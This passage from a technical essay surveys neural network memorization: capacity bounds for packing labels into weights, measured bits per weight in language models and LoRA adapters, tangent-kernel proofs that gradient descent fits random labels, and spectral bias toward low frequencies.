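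Reading a digit out of a number takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a group has the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, stored as the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. Doubling it gives 1.375. The whole-number part, 1, is the first label, which leaves 0.375. Doubling that gives 0.75, so the second label is 0. The next two doublings, again keeping only the fractional part each time, give 1.5 and 1.0, so the last two labels are both 1. ReLU layers can do an equivalent operation.

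If the network splits n entries into g groups, it needs a few weights per group to store the long numbers. It also needs a few layers for each of the n/g entries in a group, because it reads them one after another. Every group uses the same reading layers, so the total number of weights is proportional to g + n/g, which is smallest when g = √n.

This network is a lookup table, with a long list of entries and a short procedure for finding the right one. But using fewer weights doesn't reduce the total number of bits. With √n weights, the counting limit requires about √n bits in each. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 224, so each of 224 weights would have to hold around 740 bits. Vardi and colleagues prove more generally that n^(1−ε) weights need about n^ε bits each, for any ε between 0 and one half. Their proof also accounts for the information in the choice of which units to connect, which adds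 only a logarithmic number of bits per weight.

Increasing precision beyond √n bits does not further reduce the number of weights needed. Even with unlimited precision, a ReLU network with p weights can produce every possible labeling of at most about p² inputs. This limit follows from work by Goldberg and Jerrum in 1995.

### Trading width for depth

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a network's size by its width W and depth L instead of its total number of weights. If the inputs are not too close together and the number of classes is moderate, a network can memorize n examples when WL is about √n. Such a network has about W²L weights, or n/L, so a deeper network needs fewer weights. The table applies this to a million examples in two classes. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the proportions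 between its entries are meaningful.

| Depth | Width | Weights | Bits each weight must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | a small constant | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Vardi and colleagues had already covered the last row and given a version with limited depth. Yang and Yang cover the range between for any inputs with a minimum separation, using networks that read several entries of a group in parallel. They also prove lower bounds showing that the tradeoff is close to the best possible.

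They describe two cases where depth doesn't help. If the labels can be any real numbers instead of a fixed set of classes, W²L must be at least about n, because storing n unrelated real numbers takes n adjustable parameters. The same bound holds if some inputs may be exponentially close together, a result Yang and Yang credit to Siegel (2026). The addresses are then about as long as the whole list of labels, so the network can no longer read them efficiently.

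These bounds cover the hardest possible labels, and most data sets are easier. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) bound the size of the network using the arrangement of the classes instead of the number of examples. They cover each class with balls that may extend almost to the boundary with the other class. Their bound depends on the number of balls needed and how close the classes are. Two distant clusters need only a few balls, however many examples they contain. Random labels should be close to the worst case, since neighboring examples often have different labels and most examples would need their own ball.

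The networks that Dirksen and colleagues study give the same output for a picture and a shifted copy of it, so no setting of the weights can label the two differently, even in a network with more capacity.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. Zhang and colleagues solve a system of equations, Vardi and colleagues write the labels into the weights by hand, and Dirksen and colleagues use their own randomized algorithm. Vardi and colleagues list as an open problem whether standard training can memorize n examples with far fewer than n weights.

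Training probably couldn't find the packed solution. To read the 700th binary digit of a weight, the network has to double the weight about 700 times, so the output changes roughly 2^700 times as fast as the weight does. A gradient step of any practical size would scramble nearly every label in the group. Standard 32-bit numbers also couldn't hold such a weight.

In experiments by Park and colleagues, trained deep networks often memorized better than shallow ones with a similar number of weights. But shallow, wide networks often generalized better at the same training accuracy, so storing more labels per weight does not necessarily make a network better for ordinary use.

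### The cost of a smooth or robust fit

The output of the three-label network above swings between 2 and −2, although its labels are only 0 and 1. Avoiding such swings can take many more weights. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for many kinds of data, a smooth fit needs d times as many weights as a fit of any kind, where d is the dimension of the inputs. For n noisy labels and p weights, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about

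√(nd/p),

so it stays moderate only if p is around nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, which is 93 times the size of the small Inception network.

This argument also works by counting functions. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian data and some other distributions, which implies that any smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs. A single function with Lipschitz constant K therefore has only about an e^(−nd/K²) chance of matching the noise in n labels. A network with p weights of moderate size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/K², and solving for K gives the formula. The limit on weight size matters because it excludes the packed networks, whose weights are exponentially large.

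Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions, so the figure of 154 million is only an illustration. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and concludes that a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. Without the assumption, the lower bound on steepness becomes n^(1/d) for general data in a bounded region, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). As more examples fill the region, some with different labels end up close together, and the function has to be steep between them. In thousands of dimensions, the examples have so much room that this bound is negligible. *Does Order Matter* also describes recent work that extends the law from squared error to the losses used for classification.

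A related requirement is that the network give the right label everywhere within some distance of each training example. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express this distance as a fraction ρ of half the smallest gap between examples with different labels. At ρ = 1 the regions would touch. They find three ranges, again apart from constants and logarithms:

| Range of ρ | Weights that are enough | Where the range ends for CIFAR-10 |
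|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | 0.00000007 |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | 0.0036 |
| From there to 1 | n d² ρ⁴ | 1 |

Robustness needs no extra weights when the changes to the input are far too small to see. For larger changes, the number of weights known to be enough is much greater than the number known to be necessary. Kim and colleagues prove that for some data sets the first hidden layer must have at least ρ²d units when n is larger than d. With ρ = 0.5 and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that means 768 units with 3,072 input weights each, or about 2.4 million weights. The construction for the same case uses around 29 billion. Neither bound establishes how many weights a network would need to learn such a robust fit through training.

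### What trained language models store

Morris and colleagues measured how much information training stores in a model's weights. They trained on random strings so that the models had nothing to generalize from. Each string had 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, and each token was chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log2 2,048 = 11 bits, and each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

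Their measure uses the same link between prediction and compression as the cross-entropy loss. A string x takes −log2 p(x) bits to encode, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole string. An untrained model needs about 704 bits or more. If a trained model needs only 100, it must hold 604 bits of information about that string. Morris and colleagues add up these savings across the training strings. They repeat the experiment with larger and larger data sets and take the highest total as the model's capacity.

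"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" trained GPT-2-style Transformers from scratch on data sets of random strings. The models had 1 to 8 layers and 100,000 to 20 million weights, and each was trained for a million steps. They memorized small data sets completely. On larger ones, the number of bits they stored levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of weights. One model with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, equal to the full content of about 35,700 strings.

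With 16-bit weights, the average capacity was 3.51 bits per weight, and individual designs ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Morris and colleagues' overall estimate is about 3.6. With 32-bit weights, the average rose only 9%, to 3.83, although the counting limit doubled. Training uses about 22% of the available bits at 16-bit precision and 12% at 32-bit, so it does very little of the packing that the √n theorem depends on.

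These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold. Gradient descent may not find the best weights, and for one model that Morris and colleagues studied, the stored total on the two largest data sets they examined would probably have kept rising with more training. Adding up savings string by string can also miss some information. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, this sum on average never exceeds what the model holds about the whole data set.

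Memorization is harder to measure in text than in random strings because a model that knows English can compress a sentence it hasn't stored. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the bits that a model saves beyond a reference model trained on much more text. By this measure, models stored details of single passages until their capacity was full, then stored fewer of these details as the data set grew. Predictions on new text got worse as the data approached the capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. As one possible explanation, Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalization.

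Current language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that data. The estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models, but even if it were far too low, the model could not store a lookup table of its training text.

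### Why measurements of capacity differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. They counted only facts, while Morris and colleagues counted every bit by which a model shortens the code for a string. A model trained on facts probably uses some of its weights for the wording around them, which a count of facts leaves out. According to Morris and colleagues, the earlier estimate also relied on quantization (rounding the weights to fewer bits).

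Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, show how much the result depends on the setup even when the data and the measure stay the same. They used the random strings of Morris and colleagues but trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. The two matrices share a dimension called the rank, r, and together they have r weights for each input and each output of the existing matrix. The table gives the results for a model with 2.2 million weights, in bits per trainable weight. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately.

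| What they trained | Trainable weights | After 16,000 steps | After 64,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
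| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| 190 trained input vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Training time explains part of the spread. Stopping the LoRA and full-model runs at 16,000 steps would have lowered the estimates by 14% to 34%, and they were still rising slowly when the runs ended. The full-model estimate is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision.

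How much a network can store also depends on where its weights are. The MLP adapter stored 51% more per weight than an attention adapter of nearly the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a published model with half a billion weights, it stored more than four times as much per weight. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter changes the network's state at a given position directly, whereas an attention adapter changes it through averages over earlier positions.

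The frozen model can also prevent an adapter from using its full capacity. When Tan and colleagues attached the rank-16 adapter to a model with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per weight. This was because the model's final outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, which limits the saving to about half of the 11 bits per token. When they added a single trainable weight that multiplied all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, more than it did on a pretrained model.

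A pretrained model initially encodes random strings inefficiently because it was trained on real text. The small pretrained model needed 1,165 bits for a random string that contains 704 bits of information. An adapter's measured storage for each string is zero until the adapter removes this excess.

The last row of the table shows that training can store far less than is provably possible. It covers prompt tuning, in which the only trainable weights are vectors placed in front of the model's input. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and Lin (2025) that a Transformer of constant size can memorize n strings of length N with a prompt of length about √(nN), which is another packed solution. The trained vectors stored 0.19 bits per weight, one sixteenth of what a LoRA adapter of the same size held.

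Ordinary training does not always fill a network's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition using supervised training, which pushes the model toward given answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards only answers the model produces itself. At the same accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. The researchers also planted secret numbers in the answers to some examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never produced the secrets by chance.

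Image networks trained on random labels may store more or fewer bits per weight than Transformers trained on random strings, but in Attri and Guth's capacity frontier the number of weights also grows almost in proportion to the number of labels. At 3.6 bits per weight, the small Inception network could store 5.9 million bits, 36 times what the random CIFAR-10 labels require. Even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye report, it could store almost eight times what the labels require.

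## Why gradient descent can fit labels that follow no rule

The capacity theorems assume that someone who knows the labels chooses the weights. Training instead starts from random weights and follows the gradient, so it could in principle stop while the network still gets many labels wrong. Wide networks rarely stop there. Each training example has its own gradient, and when a network has many more weights than examples, these gradients usually point in independent directions. For any one example, some change to the weights then corrects the network's error without changing its outputs on the others. This depends little on what the labels are.

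### One gradient per example

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a proof. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(w_r·x, 0).

Each output weight a_r is set randomly to +1 or −1 and stays fixed, while gradient descent trains the input weights w_r. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the labels. Because the loss is not convex in the weights, it is hard to analyze how the weights change during training, so Du and colleagues tracked the network's outputs on the training examples instead.

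Write u_i for the output on example i, y_i for its label, and g_i for the gradient of u_i with respect to the weights. A step of size η on the whole training set changes the weights by η Σ_j (y_j − u_j) g_j. Every example contributes its own gradient, multiplied by its own error. To a first approximation, the output on example i then changes by

η Σ_j H_ij (y_j − u_j), where H_ij = g_i · g_j.

The numbers H_ij form the tangent kernel matrix, with one row and one column per training example. (This H is unrelated to the class of functions in the Rademacher bound.) Each entry H_ij measures how much a training step on example j changes the output on example i. If every entry off the diagonal were zero, a step on one example would not change the outputs on the others, as in a lookup table.

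For a very wide network and inputs of length 1, the entry depends only on the angle θ between the two inputs:

H_ij = cos θ × (π − θ) / 2π.

It is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart, and zero for inputs at right angles.

Gradients are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them is zero only when all the coefficients are zero. The gradient of the loss is such a sum, with the errors as coefficients. If the gradients are independent, the gradient of the loss is zero only when every error is zero, so training can't settle at a point where the network still gets any label wrong. The labels affect only the size of the errors, so the argument holds for any labels.

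A linear model's gradients on CIFAR-10 are not linearly independent. The gradient of its output is the input itself, which has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training examples can have independent gradients. In a ReLU network, g_i contains a copy of x_i for every hidden unit that is active on example i and zeros for every unit that is not. A random unit is active on exactly one of two inputs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them, so a wide network has many such units for any two inputs. Du and colleagues prove that the gradients of an infinitely wide network are independent if no two inputs are parallel.

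Independence also requires at least one weight for every output that training has to control. The small Inception network has 500,000 outputs to control (ten classes for each of 50,000 pictures) and about 3.3 weights for each output. This mechanism therefore cannot explain how training might fit n labels with only √n weights.

### The error after k steps

Suppose that H stays constant during training and that all the outputs start at zero. If e = y − u is the list of errors, one step turns e into e − ηHe. To see what many steps do, we can write e as a combination of the eigenvectors v_1, …, v_n of H, which are patterns that H only rescales. Each eigenvector is a list of n numbers, one per example, with length 1 and at right angles to the others. The eigenvalue λ_i is the factor by which H rescales v_i, and all the eigenvalues are positive exactly when the gradients are independent.

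At the start, the errors equal the labels, and the part of the labels that lies along v_i has size v_i·y. Each step multiplies this part of the error by 1 − ηλ_i and leaves it separate from the other parts. After k steps its size is (1 − ηλ_i)^k (v_i·y). Because the eigenvectors are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the whole error list:

‖y − u(k)‖ = √( Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)² ).

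Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that a wide enough network with small starting weights follows this formula to any chosen accuracy. If every eigenvalue is positive and η is below 2 divided by the largest one, each factor 1 − ηλ_i lies between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks to zero for every possible list of labels.

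Take η = 0.5 and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. Each step halves the component along the first eigenvector, which falls below 1% of its starting size in 7 steps, since 0.5^7 is 0.0078. The other component keeps 99.5% of its size at each step and needs about 920 steps to fall as far. (The proof requires a much smaller η, which lengthens both times.)

For two inputs of length 1 about 3 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are almost exactly 1 and 0.01. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 has the same value for both inputs, and the one with eigenvalue 0.01 has opposite values. The network can learn to give the two inputs either the same label or opposite labels, but opposite labels take about 130 times as many steps.

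### How wide the network has to be

In a real network H changes as the weights move, so a proof has to show that the change is small. H depends on which hidden units are active on which inputs. A unit switches on or off for an input only if its weights cross the boundary between the two states, and weights that start far from the boundary must move far to cross it.

Du and colleagues show that each unit's weights move at most a distance proportional to 1/√m. In a wide network, many of these tiny movements add up to the required change in the output. Small movements keep H close to its starting value, so its smallest eigenvalue stays positive. The error then shrinks exponentially, which keeps the total movement small. They prove that all these conditions hold together throughout training if the width is at least of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H for an infinitely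 wide network and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep networks, including convolutional ones, and to SGD. They assume that any two inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and one over this distance. For classification, they prove that training reaches 100% accuracy on the training set. Their proof shows that the outputs of the hidden layers barely change when the weights move a little from their starting values. It also shows that the contributions of different examples do not cancel in the total gradient. Distinct inputs stay distinct in every layer, so fixing one example's contribution leaves the others random enough to prevent this.

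They acknowledge that their polynomials are large. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) gives the simplest proof for deep networks, and it needs only one wide layer. If the last hidden layer's outputs for the n examples are linearly independent, then for any labels there is a setting of the final weights that fits them, so the proof only has to show that the outputs stay independent during training. The table compares the widths for CIFAR-10, leaving out constants, logarithms and every factor except n.

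| Result | Width needed | At n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier deep-network proofs cited by Nguyen, every hidden layer | n⁸ | 4 × 10^37 |
| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer | n⁶ | 2 × 10^28 |
| Nguyen, deep network, one wide layer | n³ | 10^14 |
| Nguyen, one hidden layer | n² | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| Nguyen, specially chosen starting weights | n | 50,000 |

The required width also depends on the type of hidden unit. According to *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022), Kawaguchi and Huang proved in 2020 that a width proportional to n is enough for smooth units such as sigmoids.

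The plain network with one hidden layer that fitted 99.34% of the random CIFAR-10 labels had about 1.2 million weights in total, far below most of these widths. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists this gap as an important open problem, since in realistic networks the number of *weights*, not the width, is a constant multiple of n. The theorems prove that gradient descent can memorize arbitrary labels, but most of these theorems do not apply to the networks in which researchers have observed it doing so.

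Much narrower networks are enough when the labels have a pattern. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, proved that the width needs to grow only as a power of log n if the tangent kernel can separate the classes with a clear margin. Random labels lack such a margin, so the result does not reduce the width needed to memorize them.

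### Why true labels fit faster

The formula for the error after k steps explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. The early convergence proofs could not explain this because they treated all labels alike. The eigenvalues depend only on the inputs, and the labels determine how much of the error lies along each eigenvector. The network fits labels quickly if they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

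Arora and colleagues checked this on pictures from two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10. They computed H from the pictures and measured the component of the labels along each of its eigenvectors. The eigenvalues fell off quickly. True labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels had components of about equal size along all of them. They also tested the worst possible labels, which are the entries of the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Training on these labels was extremely slow, as expected from the formula.

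The example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one label list has 99% of its squared length along the fast eigenvector, and another has half along each eigenvector. Both errors converge to zero, but with η = 0.5, the error falls below a tenth of its starting size after 6 steps for the first list and after 391 for the second.

Actual slowdowns are smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues described theirs as a small constant factor. Part of the difference may come from measuring accuracy instead of loss. With labels of +1 and −1, the network classifies an example correctly as soon as its error on that example is below 1, so it can get every label right long before the slow components of the error have vanished.

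Gradient descent fits some label patterns quickly because inputs separated by a small angle have similar gradients, so a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. Patterns that give similar inputs similar labels therefore tend to have large eigenvalues, and smooth functions are easy to learn for the same reason.

### How far the weights must travel

Labels that fit slowly also require a larger change in the weights. Arora and colleagues show that the weights of a very wide network end up at a distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y) from where they started, where

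yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_i·y)² / λ_i.

For the two inputs 3 degrees apart, if both labels are 1, the squared distance the weights move is about 2/1, so the distance is about 1.4. If the labels are opposite, the squared distance is about 2/0.01, so the distance is about 14.

This distance leads to a generalization bound that depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues apply the Rademacher bound only to weights within the distance that training actually covers, instead of to everything the network could compute. The resulting bound on the expected loss for new inputs, apart from a term that vanishes for large n, is

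√( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n ).

The complexity measure of Arora and colleagues does not depend on the network's width, and anyone can compute it from the training data without training a network. On two-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, the measure rose as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, and it closely followed the trend in test error.

For fully random labels of +1 and −1, the bound is uninformative, as it should be. The average of yᵀH⁻¹y over such labels is the sum of 1/λ_i. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and their reciprocals sum to at least 2n. The bound is therefore about 2 or more, while the loss can't exceed 1.

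Neither the formula for the error nor the generalization bound contains the length of a program. A linear rule can therefore take many bits to describe and still have a small bound. Suppose the label of a picture x is β·x, where β is a list of 3,072 random coefficients scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Writing down β at 16 bits per coefficient takes about 49,000 bits. But Arora and colleagues prove that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for any such rule, however many examples it labels. With 50,000 examples, the generalization bound is about 0.02.

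The worst-case labels have a short description given the pictures, yet no label vector of the same length takes longer to fit. A short program can compute H from the pictures using its one-line formula, find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and print it to any fixed precision, so K(y|x) is small. In this regime, the relation between the labels and the eigenvectors of H determines how quickly a network learns and how well it generalizes.

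### Agreement between gradients

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) gives a related account that does not require H to stay constant. Suppose the gradients of examples a and b each have a private part, which helps only that example, and a shared part, which helps both. The shared part appears twice in the sum of the two gradients and each private part only once, so the weights move further in the direction that helps both examples.

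A small step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the total gradient. If m examples have gradients of equal length G, the squared length of their sum is mG² when the gradients are at right angles to each other and m²G² when they all point in the same direction. With 100 examples, the step lowers the loss 100 times as much in the second case. The loss still falls when the gradients are at right angles, but more slowly, so the network can fit random labels.

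Chatterjee tested this on MNIST with a network of 2,048 hidden units, after permuting the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples. The network reached 100% training accuracy every time, but more slowly when more labels were wrong. When only some labels were permuted, it learned the examples with unchanged labels faster than the others.

Other theories also predict this order, so a second experiment is more informative. Chatterjee changed gradient descent to weaken directions that only a few examples support. For each weight, the procedure takes the gradients of the 100 examples in the batch and clips the c largest and the c smallest to the nearest remaining value. With 25% of the labels permuted, about 77.5% of the examples still have their correct label, because some permuted labels stay the same by chance. When c was 2 or more, training accuracy did not rise above the share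 of correct labels, at this or the other noise levels. Clipping a few extreme gradients per weight therefore stopped the network from memorizing the wrong labels, although the network had ample capacity to do so and the procedure had no information about which labels were wrong.

This is good evidence that memorization relies on directions that few examples share. However, the clipped updates no longer follow the gradient of the loss, and with heavy clipping both training and test accuracy peaked and then declined. The experiments also used only small, plain networks on an easy data set. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), Chatterjee and Zielinski found more evidence for a link between agreement and generalization in a 2020 follow-up, but they called the link "complicated".

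The same idea explains a toy data set in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), which has two versions. In both, each example's gradient has one coordinate that no other example uses. In the version that imitates real data, the gradient also has one coordinate that all examples share. Replacing the average gradient with the median removes the unshared coordinates and keeps the shared one. The model can then no longer memorize, and the gap between training and test performance disappears in both versions. With m examples, the tangent kernel H of the version that imitates real data has one eigenvalue of m + 1, whose eigenvector gives every example the same value, and its other eigenvalues are all 1. As long as H stays fixed, agreement between gradients and large eigenvalues describe the same thing.

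### Networks whose features change

In the convergence proofs, every hidden unit stays close to its random starting point. The features (the outputs of the hidden layers) then hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) links this behavior, called lazy training, to poor guarantees of generalization. In practice, networks do change their features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that the usual weight scaling leads to lazy training when the width is infinite and the steps are small, but that finite networks with the same scaling learn features and generalize well.

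Features also change during training on random labels. Maennel and colleagues found that first-layer filters align with the principal directions of the images. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, neighboring inner layers aligned early in training on random labels but lost this alignment later, while with true labels they stayed aligned. A fixed kernel can't account for either observation, because its features don't change during training.

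The fall in the number of presentations that Attri and Guth measured is even harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. If the network trains on just one of the two inputs 3 degrees apart, with η = 0.5, the only eigenvalue is 0.5, and seven presentations leave 0.75^7, or 13%, of the error. If it trains on both with random labels, seven presentations of each leave a typical error of 68%, because on average half of the labels' squared length lies along the slow eigenvector.

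More examples generally make this worse. They leave the average eigenvalue at 0.5 but tend to spread the eigenvalues further apart, which adds more training time for the slow components than it saves for the fast ones. With a fixed kernel, squared error and small steps, the number of presentations needed to memorize random labels should therefore stay level or rise as the data set grows, but Attri and Guth saw it fall.

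Attri and Guth's networks used cross-entropy and steps of ordinary size, so the comparison is not exact. But they also used the maximal-update parametrization (μP), which scales each layer's starting weights and step size so that features keep changing even in very wide networks. A kernel that improves during the first several hundred updates would explain why every example benefits from a fixed amount of preparation. Attri and Guth suggest measuring how gradients align to find the cause of the effect.

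In the closest theory for this regime, *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that infinitely wide networks under μP move their features far from the starting values while keeping the features of different examples linearly independent in every layer. If training converges, the update to the final layer must be zero. That update is a sum of the examples' features, with coefficients that depend on their errors. Since the features are independent, every coefficient must be zero, so the network has reached the lowest possible loss. This is the earlier argument about independent gradients, applied to features that training has changed.

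The theorem's conditions concern only the inputs and the hidden units, so it covers random labels. No two inputs may be at right angles, and no input may have inner products of equal size with two others. Data drawn from a continuous distribution meet both conditions with probability 1. The hidden units must be smooth, which allows tanh and SiLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) but excludes the ReLU. In experiments with three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that μP was the only one of four scalings under which wide networks both changed their features substantially and kept them diverse. The theorem does not guarantee that training converges, and it gives no estimate of how long memorization takes or how wide a finite network must be.

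Mean-field theory also describes how features change during training. It treats the hidden units as a cloud of moving particles (*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, 2026). According to *Ultra-fast feature learning*, most mean-field convergence results are qualitative and lack explicit rates. Some versions of the theory add random noise to every training step, but this noise has a different structure from the noise that SGD gets by sampling examples.

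*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives some training examples random labels and the rest labels that follow a learnable rule, then calculates the error on each kind. The version of the model with a hidden layer uses fixed random features, so it does not describe how features change while a network memorizes. None of these theories yet has an equivalent of the eigenvalue formula that predicts how long a network with changing features takes to fit a given list of labels.

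## Smooth functions that take many bits to specify

A network that has memorized random labels has learned a long description that doesn't help it label new pictures. When a function is smooth, meaning that its output changes little when its input changes a little, a network can learn a long description and also generalize to new inputs. The random linear rule with 3,072 coefficients was one example. Sums of waves are another large group of examples, and a simple rule gives the training time for waves.

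### Low frequencies first

Suppose the input x is an angle on a circle. The wave sin(kx) goes up and down k times around the circle, and k is its frequency. Almost any function on the circle is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each multiplied by a coefficient. The function is smooth, or low-frequency, if the coefficients of the high-frequency waves are small.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency waves last. The order stayed the same when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, even though the high-frequency waves then made up most of the initial error. They called this tendency spectral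 bias.

Fast waves also need more precise weights. When the researchers shifted the trained weights by a small random amount, the fast waves in the network's output degraded much more than the slow ones. Part of their explanation is that fast waves are steep, but the size of a ReLU network's weights limits how steep its output can be, and the weights grow only gradually during training.

They then trained on two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave to the labels as noise. Slow waves clearly worsened the network's performance on clean held-out data. Fast waves hardly affected its best score, because performance peaked early, when the network had learned the true labels but had not yet begun to fit the noise. Arpit and colleagues saw the same early peak with random labels, which contain all frequencies about equally.

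Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, report that networks, including the large image network VGG16, often fit low frequencies first on MNIST and CIFAR-10 too. Some other step-by-step methods, such as the Jacobi method for solving large systems of equations, remove high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues attribute neural networks' tendency to fit low frequencies first to the smoothness of the usual activation functions, the nonlinear functions that hidden units apply.

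### Why time grows as the square of frequency

The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel measure this tendency. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives them, along with the eigenvectors, for inputs spread evenly around a circle. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs. Multiplying a list of outputs by the kernel matrix replaces each output with a weighted sum of the outputs around it, in which near neighbors count most. If the outputs form a wave, the result is a wave of the same frequency but a different height, so the waves are the eigenvectors, and the factor by which the height changes is the eigenvalue. A fast wave has peaks and troughs close together, which nearly cancel in the sum, so its eigenvalue is small.

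For a network whose hidden units have trainable thresholds, the eigenvalue at odd frequencies of 3 or more is

λ_k = 1 / (π²k²),

and at even frequencies it approaches the same value as k grows. The square comes from the ReLU. Its kink gives the kernel a sharp corner at angle zero, and the wave coefficients of a function with a corner shrink as 1/k².

Each training step multiplies the error along a wave by 1 − ηλ_k, where η is the step size. The error therefore falls to 5% of its starting size in about 3/(ηλ_k) steps, since ln 20 ≈ 3. The number of steps grows as k². The table uses the exact eigenvalues that Basri and colleagues derived.

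| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Training time, with k = 1 as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 |
| 100 | 0.0000101 | 22,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000101 | 2,230,000 |

The derivation assumes evenly distributed inputs, squared error, small steps and a single very wide hidden layer whose features barely change. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), later proofs of spectral bias also cover unevenly distributed inputs.

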